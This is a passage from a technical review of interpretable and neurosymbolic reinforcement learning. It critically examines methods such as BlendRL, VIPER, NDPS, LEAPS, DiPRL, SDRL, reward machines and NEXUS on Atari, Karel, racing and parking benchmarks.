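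Shindo and colleagues also changed two of the games. They removed the falling coconuts from Kangaroo, and made both Kangaroo and Donkey Kong repeat their first level from random starting positions. Some of the other scores come from earlier publications, so the comparison in these two games may be uneven. Seaquest was unmodified, but BlendRL still had an object list and human strategy that PPO lacked, so the result can't show how much the logical form contributed.

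When Shindo and colleagues replaced the blending rules with a neural network that sets β, the average return (on a different scale from the game scores) fell from 186 to 92 in Kangaroo and from 40 to 18 in Seaquest. The neural version tended to rely on only one of the two policies. In another test, they hid each detected object from a trained agent with a probability of 10% to 50%, and returns dropped substantially. If a detector misses an enemy, the blending rules can give control to the logical policy just when the agent needs to react. A pure pixel agent doesn't have this weakness, but the mixture shares it with symbolic agents even though one of its two policies works from the image.

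### What stays readable in a mixture

With a neural blender, a reader could follow the rules but not tell when they affect the agent's actions. Blending rules are better because they describe when the network takes over, though they don't describe what it will choose.

These situations are common in Seaquest. Early in training, BlendRL relied mainly on its rules. As it improved, it reached stages with more enemies and left a growing share of decisions to the network, so the readable part of the policy covered less of its behaviour.

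The learned blending weights make this worse. In Seaquest, "use the network if an enemy is close" has a weight of 0.98, while "use the rules if oxygen is low" has a weight of 0.02. The logical policy has a rule that sends the submarine up when oxygen is low, but with a shark nearby that rule has almost no influence. Whether the submarine surfaces then depends on what the network has learned about oxygen from pixels.

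The action rules in Seaquest are also hard to interpret as a policy. Their weights all lie between 0.21 and 0.24, and Shindo and colleagues describe applying a softmax directly to the action values. With six actions, a fully satisfied rule of weight 0.21 would then raise its action's probability only from 17% to about 20%. Unless the program rescales the values first, the printed rules have little effect on what the submarine does.

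The meaning of a rule depends on the function behind each predicate. The name full_divers suggests that all six divers are on board. In the code that Shindo and colleagues print, its truth value is sigmoid(1/(6 − n)), where n is the number of divers collected and the sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. This gives 1 for six divers, but 0.54 for none. The listing may simplify the real program. If it doesn't, the rule that gives control to the logical policy when the submarine is full always has a truth value above 0.5, even when no divers are on board.

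BlendRL can also explain individual decisions. It computes which atoms in the logical part most affect the chosen action, and it highlights the pixels that influence the network. Shindo and colleagues found that the logical part still produces clear explanations when the network is controlling the agent, and that these explanations can omit the monkey the agent is reacting to. The display shows β next to the explanations, but a reader who overlooks it may accept an explanation that had little to do with the action.

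## Policies written as programs and decision trees

The printed rules of the agents above are often only part of the policy, whereas a decision tree or a short program can be the whole policy, with exactly one action for each situation. Such policies are harder to train because, like true-or-false rules, they lack the smooth gradients that ordinary gradient descent needs. To get around this, researchers mostly either train a neural network and fit a program to its behaviour, a form of distillation, or search directly among the programs of a small language.

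### Copying a network into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which turns a trained network into a decision tree. It repeats these steps:

1. Let the current policy play several games. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. For each state in these games, record the action that the network would choose.
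3. Add these examples to the ones from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the collection, favouring states where a wrong action would cost a lot.
5. Fit a new tree to the training set with a standard algorithm.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation.

Apart from step 4, this is an older method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to states that the network never visits. A tree fitted only to the network's games would have no examples of how to recover from them.

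DAgger uses only the network's chosen actions, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out, and ignores its Q-values. VIPER uses the Q-values to weight each state:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a), with the minimum over all actions

V(s) is the value of following the network from that state. If the ball in Pong is at the far end of the screen and the Q-values of the three moves are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, the weight is 0.02. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the values are 0.90, −0.75 and −0.80, the weight is 1.70, so VIPER draws this state 85 times as often as the first.

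How often an extracted policy agrees with the network can be a badly misleading measure of how well it performs. Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which always going left matches the best policy in every state but one and earns nothing, while always going right differs from that policy in almost every state and earns nearly the maximum reward.

In Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. VIPER needed only three nodes to balance a pole on a cart, but 9,757 to control a simulated running robot. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* reports that VIPER's trees don't give the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a person can trace a decision through a deep VIPER tree only with a computer's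 help, so the tree is not simulatable.

### Why a tree is easier to verify

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly for formal verification, which means proving that a policy has some property in every state it covers, including untested ones. Each branching node in a tree compares one number with a threshold, so each leaf assigns a single action to a box-shaped region of states.

This makes it easy to compute how far the sensor readings can be off before the action changes. A program measures the distance from the current state to every box with a different action and takes the smallest. Suppose a one-test tree moves the paddle right when the ball is at least 5 units to its right, and otherwise keeps it still. If the ball is 3 units to the right, any error below 2 units leaves the action unchanged.

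Many neural networks also divide the state space into regions with a simple formula in each. But the regions depend on which units are active, and the number of combinations a verifier may have to consider grows very quickly with network size. For the Pong tree, the distance calculation took under 3 seconds per state. Reluplex, a leading tool for verifying networks at the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The calculation also takes longer for larger trees, with the larger DAgger tree taking 36 to 40 seconds.

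Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a decision tree never loses a simplified version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The proof must show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always bounces back up within 40 time steps. Because the game's motion and the tree's choices are linear within each region, the problem reduces to a long list of linear inequalities for an automatic solver.

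The 31-node tree had played perfectly in ordinary test games, but the solver found a case where it loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network handled this case correctly, so the copying had introduced the error. Adding one test at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle slightly prevented the loss, and in both cases the solver then proved that the tree never loses. Each check took about 5 seconds.

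Such proofs require the equations of motion. Bastani and colleagues didn't have these equations for Atari Pong, so they could check whether the decision tree was robust to sensor errors but not whether it played correctly. For the cart-pole task, they proved safety only for the first ten time steps and with a linear approximation of the physics.

### Fitting a program to a racing driver

A tree of threshold tests is poorly suited to smooth control, such as pressing an accelerator. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used a richer language for policies in the driving simulator TORCS. Their method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), also imitates a network and adds examples from the program's own driving.

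In NDPS, a person first writes a sketch that fixes the general shape of the program. For TORCS, the sketch allows if-then-else conditions that switch between PID controllers, which compute their output from the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error. NDPS then tries similar program structures, tunes their numbers to match the network's actions, and stops when the reward no longer improves.

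One of the resulting programs controls acceleration:

target = 0.44 if −0.001 < track position < 0.001, otherwise 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 · (target − RPM) + 0.01 · (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 · (previous RPM − current RPM)

RPM is the engine speed on the simulator's scale, and each error is the target minus the RPM at that time. If the RPM has been steady at 0.40, the output is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.16, when the car is exactly in the middle of the track, and 0 anywhere else. The program therefore speeds the car up a little in the middle of the track and holds its speed elsewhere. It uses 2 of the 29 available sensors.

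The program was slower than the network, taking 1:02 per lap instead of 0:54 on an easy track and 2:39 instead of 1:50 on a harder one. But it finished all four tracks it had not trained on, while the network crashed on every one. The program was also less affected by faulty sensors. When Verma and colleagues blocked the RPM and track position readings half the time, it drove 1,976 metres on the easy track before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network.

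Much of this depends on the sketch. Without it, NDPS found no program in twelve hours that could complete a lap. A program with only PID controllers and no conditions was 0.04 seconds slower per lap on the easy track. Performance on that track seems to have come mainly from the engineers' knowledge that PID control suits cars.

### Searching a language directly

The other route needs no network to imitate. Researchers often test it in Karel, a grid world originally designed for teaching programming. The robot can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers. It can sense only whether the cells in front and to either side are free, and whether there is a marker where it stands. A program for finding the marker at the end of a maze could look like this:

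```
while noMarkersPresent:
    if rightIsClear:
        turnRight
        move
    else if frontIsClear:
        move
    else:
        turnLeft
```

This is the old trick of keeping a hand on the right wall. The size of the maze appears nowhere in it.

Programs in this language also have a simple form of memory. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, point out that the current position in the program acts as an internal state. Here, the action after turnRight is always move, whatever the robot senses. A decision tree's output depends only on the current input, so it has no such memory.

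Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, search for policies written as programs with a system called LEAPS. They generated 50,000 random programs and used most of them to train a network that compresses a program into a list of numbers and reconstructs it. Extra training terms give programs with similar behaviour similar lists. To solve a task, LEAPS samples lists, decodes them into programs, runs the programs, and shifts the sampling towards the lists whose programs performed best.

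On small grids, LEAPS matched or beat the neural agents in five of six tasks. Trivedi and colleagues then enlarged the grids to 100×100 for two tasks, climbing stairs and escaping a maze. The programs kept their perfect scores of 1.00, while no other method scored above 0.10.

Carvalho and colleagues found that the compressed space was unnecessary. They used hill climbing directly on the program text, starting from a random program, replacing random parts of it, moving to a better version whenever they found one, and stopping when they found none. This search matched or beat LEAPS and a successor on every task they tested. Hill climbing also got stuck on poor solutions less often in the program text than in the compressed space. The short list of useful commands therefore seems to matter more than the learned representation.

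#### State machines

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, learn loops for continuous control. Their policies are state machines, in which each mode has its own action and conditions for switching to another mode. This is their policy for leaving a tight parking space:

| Mode | Action | Switch when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward and left | Within 0.31 m of the car in front: mode 2. Clear of the space: mode 3 |
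| 2 | Backward and right | Within 0.33 m of the car behind: mode 1 |
| 3 | Forward and right | Parallel to the lane: stop |

The car can alternate between modes 1 and 2 as often as needed, so the same policy can handle tighter spaces than those in training.

Optimising the state machine directly failed even on the training tasks, so Inala and colleagues use a teacher that plans a separate, loop-free sequence of actions for each starting position. They fit the machine to these sequences, and the teacher then plans again, this time favouring sequences that the machine could produce. VIPER, by contrast, does not adapt its teacher network to what a decision tree can express.

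The machines generalised well in all six main tasks. PPO did so in only two of them, the pendulum and the swimming robot, though it also generalised in two tasks outside the main six. This comparison warrants caution because the teacher had the equations of motion, which PPO did not, and because Inala and colleagues reported only the best of five runs for each method, chosen by training performance.

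### Training a program by gradient

More recent methods train programs by gradient descent instead of having them imitate a network. As with NUDGE's rules, training produces a mixture, but a reader wants a single policy. An earlier method, π-PRL, trains a weighted mixture of programs and then keeps only the one with the largest weight. If three programs have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this discards half the weight of the mixture that produced the agent's score.

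*DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) makes the mixture narrow to one program during training. It measures how spread out the mixture is by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the weight of each program. The weights above give an entropy of 1.03, while weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. DiPRL adds a penalty, α(H − H₀), with a small target entropy H₀, and adjusts α automatically so that the agent can try different programs early on but has to settle on one later.

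| Task | π-PRL mixture | After extracting one program | After further training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

DoorKey is a grid puzzle, and the other two tasks involve simulated walking robots. In Ant CrossMaze, the mixture scored higher than DiPRL's single program, so committing to one program can still lower the score.

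For balancing a pole on a cart, DiPRL found a one-line policy with the maximum score:

if −0.16 − 0.31·position − 2.1·velocity − 6.6·angle − 2.3·angular velocity > 0, push left, otherwise push right

When the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right and everything else is zero, the sum is −0.82, so the cart moves right, back under the pole.

Hu and colleagues also compared DiPRL with VIPER. In LunarLander, VIPER scored 164, well below the 283 of the PPO network it was trained to imitate, while DiPRL scored 260. VIPER did better than DiPRL in two simpler control tasks. These results come from only three runs per method. DiPRL's language has conditions but no loops, and Hu and colleagues leave testing readability with people to future work.

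### Do programs generalise better?

Results from TORCS, Karel and parking have supported the general claim that programs transfer to new situations better than networks. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) revisited these experiments and tried to give the networks a better chance. Levi Lelis co-wrote both this paper and the hill-climbing study, so the challenge does not come from researchers hostile to programs.

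#### Car racing

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the TORCS program survived new tracks because it drove slowly. The reward at each step is

β · V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1, and Rajabpour and colleagues changed it to 0.5. For a car that points straight ahead at d = 0.6, the reward goes from 0.4V to −0.1V. Driving faster now costs reward when the car is that far from the centre.

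| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedway (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track 2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (all finished) |

So a network can finish unseen tracks, and the networks trained on Aalborg were faster than the program. But the percentages cover only networks that had learned to complete their training track, which was 13 of 30 on Speedway and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Only about a third of all the networks trained on Speedway finished either new track, while the program did so in all three of its runs.

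Rajabpour and colleagues took the results for β = 1 from the 2018 paper instead of retraining those networks. Other differences in training may therefore explain part of the improvement. They also conjecture that the programs would stop generalising if they were better optimised for speed on the training track. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

#### Karel

Trivedi and colleagues had compared LEAPS with two main kinds of network, one that saw the whole grid and a recurrent one, with a learned memory, that had the same few perceptions as the programs. Rajabpour and colleagues instead used a small, fully connected network with those perceptions plus the agent's last action. A robot going up a staircase can sense exactly the same surroundings as one going down, and the last action helps the network distinguish the two. It provides some of the information that a program gets from its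 current position in the code.

These are the average scores on 100×100 grids after training on small ones:

| Agent | Stairs | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network, whole grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recurrent network | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Small network, last action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

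In TopOff the robot adds markers where there already are some, in FourCorner it collects one from each corner, and in Harvester it collects one from every cell. The small network matched the programs in two tasks and clearly beat them in two others. Every agent failed Harvester on the large grid, and the small network had scored only 0.59 on that task even at the training size.

The sparse inputs can't be the whole explanation, because the recurrent network had them too. That network often failed on the small grids as well, so it was probably just hard to train. Rajabpour and colleagues also tried many training settings, which may have helped their network.

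#### Parking

For the parking task, Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 DQN agents, and tested each on 100 starting positions. The distance between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 metres in training and 11 to 12 in the test.

| | State machines | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, training | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Success rate, test | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Share of agents that solved all 100 test positions | 0.06 | 0.00 |

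On average, the machines and DQN did about equally well in the test. The machines lost much less of their success than DQN did, but this is a poor measure by itself, since a policy that always fails loses nothing. A better argument for programs is that two of the 30 machines solved every test position, which no DQN agent did. When the search finds the right loop, that loop also works in tighter spaces.

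It rarely finds that loop. If two in 30 runs produce a perfect machine, five runs would include at least one only about 29% of the time. Inala and colleagues' perfect result for parking was the best of five runs, so it is weak evidence of what a typical run produces.

#### A maze that needs memory

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that benchmarks should require something that is hard for networks to learn, such as using a stack or a queue to keep track of unfinished work. Their example is SparseMaze, which has corridors two cells wide. Following a wall doesn't work reliably in corridors this wide, so an agent that senses only the cells around it has to remember where it has been.

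FunSearch, a method in which a language model repeatedly proposes programs and builds on the ones that score best, produced breadth-first search for this maze after 21 rounds. This textbook algorithm puts the starting cell in a queue, then repeatedly takes the first cell from the queue and adds its unvisited neighbours at the end. It reaches all cells one step away before any that are two steps away, and so finds a shortest path. The program scored 1.00 on both 20×20 and 100×100 mazes, while a recurrent network trained with PPO scored 0.09 and 0.11.

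The comparison is much weaker than these scores suggest. FunSearch ran only once. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump around the maze, because successive cells in the queue may be far apart. The program avoids this problem by planning the whole route before the robot moves. It can do this because the prompt explained how to read the full map of walls and the goal's position, information that an agent with only local senses would not have. The language model had also very likely seen breadth-first search many times in its training data. The result shows that a language model can write a suitable planner when the full map is available. A fair test would give the network the same map or make the program discover the walls by moving.

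### Inputs, optimisation and language

In Karel, the programs' advantage over the network that saw the whole grid came largely from their inputs. The language's designers had already picked out the few facts that matter, and these take the same form on a grid of any size. When a network was given the same facts and was easy to train, it did at least as well as the programs.

Different inputs can't explain the racing results in the same way, because the network and the program search had the same 29 sensors. Weaker optimisation seems to have helped the program. It could not match the network's speed on the training track, and its gentler driving suited tracks with sharper turns. The language also helped, since it limited the program to simple controllers that used only a few of the sensors. A reward that encourages cautious driving can have a similar effect on a network, but the effect was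 much less reliable in these experiments.

Parking gives the best evidence that the language itself helps policies transfer, because a loop describes exactly the behaviour that has to carry over to tighter spaces, but this evidence comes from two successful machines out of 30. Verification is a more dependable advantage of simple programs and trees. Better inputs or a more cautious reward would not give a large network this advantage.

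## Rules and plans that direct neural skills

A symbolic policy that specifies every joystick move soon grows too long to follow. Instead, symbolic rules or a plan can select the current subtask, such as "get the key", while a neural network works out the moves. Researchers call a subtask with its own policy and conditions for starting and stopping a skill or an option. A reader can tell from the rules or plan why the agent is heading for the key, but not how it gets there.

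### Planning over skills that may not work

In *SDRL*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018) use a symbolic planner to direct a set of deep Q-networks. They tested it mainly on the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs down ladders, fetches a key (100 points) and returns to open a door (300 points). The full sequence takes more than 200 moves even with perfect play, and DQN often scores 0.

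A person first writes causal rules about moving between six locations, such as the lower left ladder and the right door. A hand-built perception program recognises these locations from the pixels. Each step from one symbolic state to another is a subtask, and there are 13 of them. Training repeats a loop:

1. The planner looks for a sequence of subtasks with a higher estimated value than the last plan. Untried subtasks start with a very high estimate, so the planner is drawn to them.
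2. A Q-network practises each subtask in the plan. It earns 1 for completing the subtask and loses 1 if the player dies.
3. A third component, the meta-controller, checks how often the subtask succeeded in the last 100 episodes. If the rate is below 90%, the subtask gets a penalty of 100. Otherwise its value follows the game's own reward.
4. The planner receives the new estimates and plans again.

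The penalty matters because a plan can be correct in theory and still include a step that the network cannot learn. In the experiment, no network learned to go straight from the lower right ladder to the key, so the planner dropped that subtask and chose a route through the lower left ladder.

The agent found the key after about 500,000 samples and reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million. It had learned ten subtasks and used seven. hDQN, a hierarchical baseline without a planner, still could not reach 400 points reliably after 2.5 million samples. But hDQN also defines its subtasks differently, by an object to reach, and Lyu and colleagues attribute part of their agent's stability to subtasks that are easier to learn. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the planner's contribution.

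A second experiment tests the effect of planning without a fixed goal. A taxi can deliver a passenger or collect a coupon worth 10 points. The reward for delivering the passenger starts at 50 points and falls by 5 after each stage of 2,000 episodes. From the eighth stage on, the best policy is to collect the coupon and ignore the passenger. SDRL switched to this policy because its planner only looks for a plan better than the last one. An earlier system that differed only in having a fixed goal, "deliver the passenger", never switched.

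*SCALAR* (2026) criticises SDRL and similar methods for assuming an accurate symbolic model, whereas Lyu and colleagues say that a coarse one is enough. SDRL can discard subtasks that turn out to be unlearnable, but it cannot add a location that the person left out. In *SCALAR*, a language model writes the conditions and effects of each skill, and the system corrects them during training by analysing recorded play.

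### Reward machines

A reward machine describes the task and needs no model of how the world works. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. At each time step, a labelling function identifies which events have just occurred, and the machine uses these events to update its state and output a reward.

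Three states and two events are enough for "get the key, then open the door", if the door counts as opened when the agent reaches it with the key.

| State | Event: at the key | Event: at the door | No event |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no key yet | Go to u₁, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| u₁, has the key | Stay, reward 0 | Go to u₂, reward 1 | Stay, reward 0 |
| u₂, finished | | | |

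Suppose the agent walks to the door, then to the key, then back to the door. The machine stays in u₀, then moves to u₁, then to u₂. Reaching the door gives a reward of 0 the first time and 1 the second, so the agent's position alone doesn't determine the reward. If the policy also receives the machine's state, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again.

The machine also lets the agent learn from events that did not happen. On its first walk to the door, the agent was in u₀ and earned nothing. The table shows that the same step in u₁ would have earned 1, and the agent adds this imagined experience to its training data. It can therefore learn the way to the door before it has picked up the key.

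Finally, the machine can generate intermediate rewards through potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to each reward without changing which policies are best. Φ assigns a number to each machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues set it to minus the state's value, which they compute as if every event were one step away. With γ = 0.9, u₁ has a value of 1 and u₀ has a value of 0.9. A step that leaves the state unchanged then adds 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 in u₀ and 0.10 in u₁, so the agent receives slightly more once it has the key.

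In gridworlds, agents with imagined experience learned much faster than plain Q-learning, and shaping helped further. In continuous environments, shaping did not help.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested a hierarchical version that trains a separate skill for each transition in the machine. It usually learned fastest at first but often settled on a worse policy, because each skill finishes as quickly as possible even when that makes the rest of the task longer. For example, if one key is 2 steps away and 10 steps from the door, and another is 4 steps away and 3 steps from the door, the skill "get a key" goes to the first, and the task takes 12 steps instead of 7. A simulated running robot that had to shuttle between two points completed about 9 laps with imagined experience and about 6 with separate skills, because the skills ran at full speed past each turning point. Separate skills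 did best on a one-way course, where rushing to the next checkpoint is also the best overall plan.

All of this depends on correct event labels. If a detector wrongly reports that the agent has reached the key, the machine moves to u₁ and the agent heads for the door without it. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) reports that earlier ways of handling uncertain labels failed in at least one test domain. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), Parac, Nodari and colleagues learn the machine itself from noisy labels and keep a probability for each machine state. Their agents did about as well as agents with handwritten machines. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a foundation model writes the machine from a description and an image of the task.

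### Rules from small problems as advice on larger ones

Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use rules that recommend actions. Some of the rules come from Hazra and De Raedt's agent, which learned them in DoorKey on a 5×5 grid with one key. One of them is

pickup(X) ← key(X), door(Y), samecolor(X,Y), notcarrying

Two other rules recommend opening a locked door with the matching key and heading for the goal once the door is open. A new agent, SR-DQN, then trains from scratch on larger grids with several keys, and the rules influence its choices.

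DQN explores by taking a random action with probability ε. SR-DQN makes this choice less random by giving each recommended action a weight of ρ and every other action a weight of 1 − ρ. If ρ = 0.8 and one of the five actions is recommended, that action has a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5 instead of 0.2.

When the agent is not exploring, it multiplies each Q-value by 1 + ε·w before choosing the highest. For example, if ε is 0.3 and the Q-values are 0.50 for the recommended "pick up" and 0.55 for "forward", the rescaled values are 0.50 × 1.24 = 0.62 and 0.55 × 1.06 = 0.58, so the agent picks up the key. The rules lose influence as ε falls during training, although in DoorKey ε stops at 0.3. The rescaling also assumes positive Q-values, because multiplying a recommended action's negative value by the larger factor lowers it further.

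Veronese and colleagues compared SR-DQN with DQN and with DQN plus a reward machine, using five random seeds. These are the DoorKey results:

| Grid | Keys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 1 | All three methods similar |
| 8×8 | 2 or 4 | SR-DQN earned more than twice DQN's return |
| 16×16 | 1 or 2 | Only SR-DQN did acceptably in both |
| 16×16 | 4 | All methods did badly |

SR-DQN also had the highest average return on two errand tasks in an office gridworld. Symbolic reasoning added at most about 5% to training time. These results show faster learning on new tasks, not zero-shot transfer, because only the rules carry over and the network still trains on each large task.

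#### When the advice is incomplete

In one office task, the agent must deliver both coffee and mail, but its rules cover only the coffee. Once the agent has the coffee, the rules recommend going to the office, which earns no reward without the mail. SR-DQN still learned the task better than the baselines.

It is harder to decide how much the agent should trust the rules. In DoorKey with four keys on the 8×8 grid, performance fell when ρ was close to 1, because the agent relied too heavily on rules from a simpler task. Performance also fell when ρ was 0.5 or lower, as expected, because at 0.5 all actions have equal weights and the rules have no effect, while lower values favour the actions that the rules do not recommend.

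Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, applied the idea to PPO and found that how much incomplete rules hurt performance depends on how they are used in training. One version raises the probability of recommended actions while the agent plays. The other adds a term to the training loss that pulls the policy towards the rules. In WaterWorld, the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a set order, and the rules cover only "red, then green". When the task also required blue and then cyan, the first version did best, with a return of nearly 0.6, and the loss-based version did worse than plain PPO. In the coffee-and-mail task, the first version learned fastest but levelled off just above 0.65, and the loss-based version finished higher. None of these experiments used deliberately false rules, so they test gaps in the advice more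 than errors.

The reward-machine baseline earned no reward in DoorKey with four keys. This is weak evidence against reward machines in general, because Murari and colleagues built the machine from the same transferred rules and gave bonuses for following them. PPO also cannot use imagined experience, because it learns only from what its current policy does.

### NEXUS: skills and rules from the game manual

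*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) presents NEXUS, an agent designed so that people can read its current goal and the reason for it. The language model GPT-4o used the game's manual and a description of the object list to draft a set of skills, a reward function for each skill, and rules for choosing between the skills.

The final Seaquest agent has three skills: fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing. Each has its own Q-network and its own reward, and all three networks learn from every step, whichever skill is in control. A selector chooses the skill afresh at every step. Emunds and colleagues compared a neural selector, which is trained on the game score, with a symbolic one that applies the first matching rule:

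| Condition, checked in order | Skill |
|---|---|
| Oxygen is low or all divers are on board | Surface |
| An enemy is close | Fight |
| A diver is available | Rescue |
| None of these | Fight |

In a mixed selector, rules decide which skills are allowed and a network chooses among them. Fighting is always allowed, rescuing is allowed if a diver is available, and surfacing is allowed if oxygen is low or the submarine is full. These short rules only partly explain the agent's behaviour. The rescue skill was in control for about 20% of all steps, which was 30% of the steps in which the rules allowed it. The rules therefore allowed it in about two-thirds of all steps, and in each of those the network chose between rescuing and at least one other skill.

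#### Three checks against 23.56

Emunds and colleagues compare the length of their selectors with that of the rules in NUDGE, which choose individual moves:

| Seaquest policy | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic selector | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, mixed selector | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The average for NUDGE is based on a reader who works down the list and checks every condition of every rule that fails, with each rule equally likely to be the one that applies. Checking every condition is unnecessary, because a rule with several required conditions fails at the first false one. If the reader always moves to the next rule at that point, the average could be as low as 10.4 conditions. But NUDGE combines weighted rules instead of stopping at the first match, so an exact simulation could require checking all 46 conditions.

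A larger problem is that the two counts measure different decisions. A reader who works through NUDGE's rules learns which way the submarine should move, but after three checks in NEXUS, the reader learns only that it should fight. A neural network then chooses between firing, turning and diving. If simulatability means that a reader can work out the action, NEXUS is not simulatable. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that their counts cover only the symbolic layer, and they leave a user study for future work.

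The conditions also depend on a list of objects that the environment supplies. Emunds and colleagues imitated a faulty detector by making 10% of detections fail and adding noise to the object attributes. When only the test games were noisy, every agent's performance in Seaquest fell significantly, though the symbolic and mixed selectors still rescued a fairly high number of divers. The losses were small when the agents were trained with the same noise. In Kangaroo, noise during testing unexpectedly improved performance.

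#### What people corrected

The researchers used GPT-4o's code as a starting point. For Seaquest, they removed one of the four proposed skills, rewrote the reward functions for the other three, set the distance and oxygen thresholds, and reordered the rules. One draft function calculated the number of divers on board as six minus the number visible on screen, so an empty screen would have counted as a full submarine. The final version reads the game's counter instead. The researchers also wrote by hand the mixed selector's rules and all the skill rewards for a third game, Crafter. The language model saved work, but the finished agent also reflects its designers' knowledge of the games.

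#### Normal and simplified games

Emunds and colleagues trained agents on the normal games and then tested them, without retraining, on versions with no enemies or other threats. PQN, a variant of DQN that trains on many games in parallel, is a baseline without skills. It received the same object list as NEXUS. The table gives the game score, followed in brackets by the number of divers collected or the percentage of the level completed:

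| Agent | Seaquest | Seaquest, no threats | Kangaroo | Kangaroo, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 1,361 (4.8) | 0 (4.0) | 950 (47%) | 339 (41%) |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 (9.2) | 0 (6.7) | 1,889 (71%) | 551 (59%) |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 (12.4) | 9,417 (41.0) | 1,030 (84%) | 449 (52%) |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 (10.8) | 2,483 (15.3) | 909 (86%) | 675 (72%) |
| NUDGE | 47 (4.1) | 113 (7.3) | 1,522 (110%) | 1,967 (102%) |
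| BlendRL | 2,139 (15.8) | 24,756 (55.6) | 1,956 (102%) | 1,944 (118%) |
| SCoBots | 1,055 | 0 | 2,777 | 0 |

The neural selector helps separate the effect of the manual from that of the symbolic form, because it has no rules but directs skills whose rewards came from the manual. In normal Seaquest, it accounts for most of the gain in score over PQN and more than half of the gain in divers. The symbolic form therefore contributed little to the score in the normal game.

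Emunds and colleagues turned the manual into extra rewards for a single network. They trained PQN on these skill rewards in three ways, including one in which the symbolic rules determined which reward applied at each moment. All three versions performed far worse than NEXUS, so having separate networks for the skills seems to matter.

The results were different in the simplified version of Seaquest, which has no enemies. The neural selector scored 0, the mixed one 2,483 and the symbolic one 9,417, so the agents did better the less their networks decided. This is probably because the neural selector had learned its preferences in a game full of enemies. The symbolic selector's rule "if a diver is available, rescue it" works just as well without them. The mixed selector has similar rules, but its network can still choose the fighting skill even when there are no enemies.

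This advantage does not appear in Kangaroo. When threats were removed, level completion fell from 84% to 52% with the symbolic selector and from 71% to 59% with the neural one, though results vary too much between runs to rank the two. When Emunds and colleagues removed the need to drink in Crafter, a survival game, all versions of NEXUS, including the neural one, did as well as before or better.

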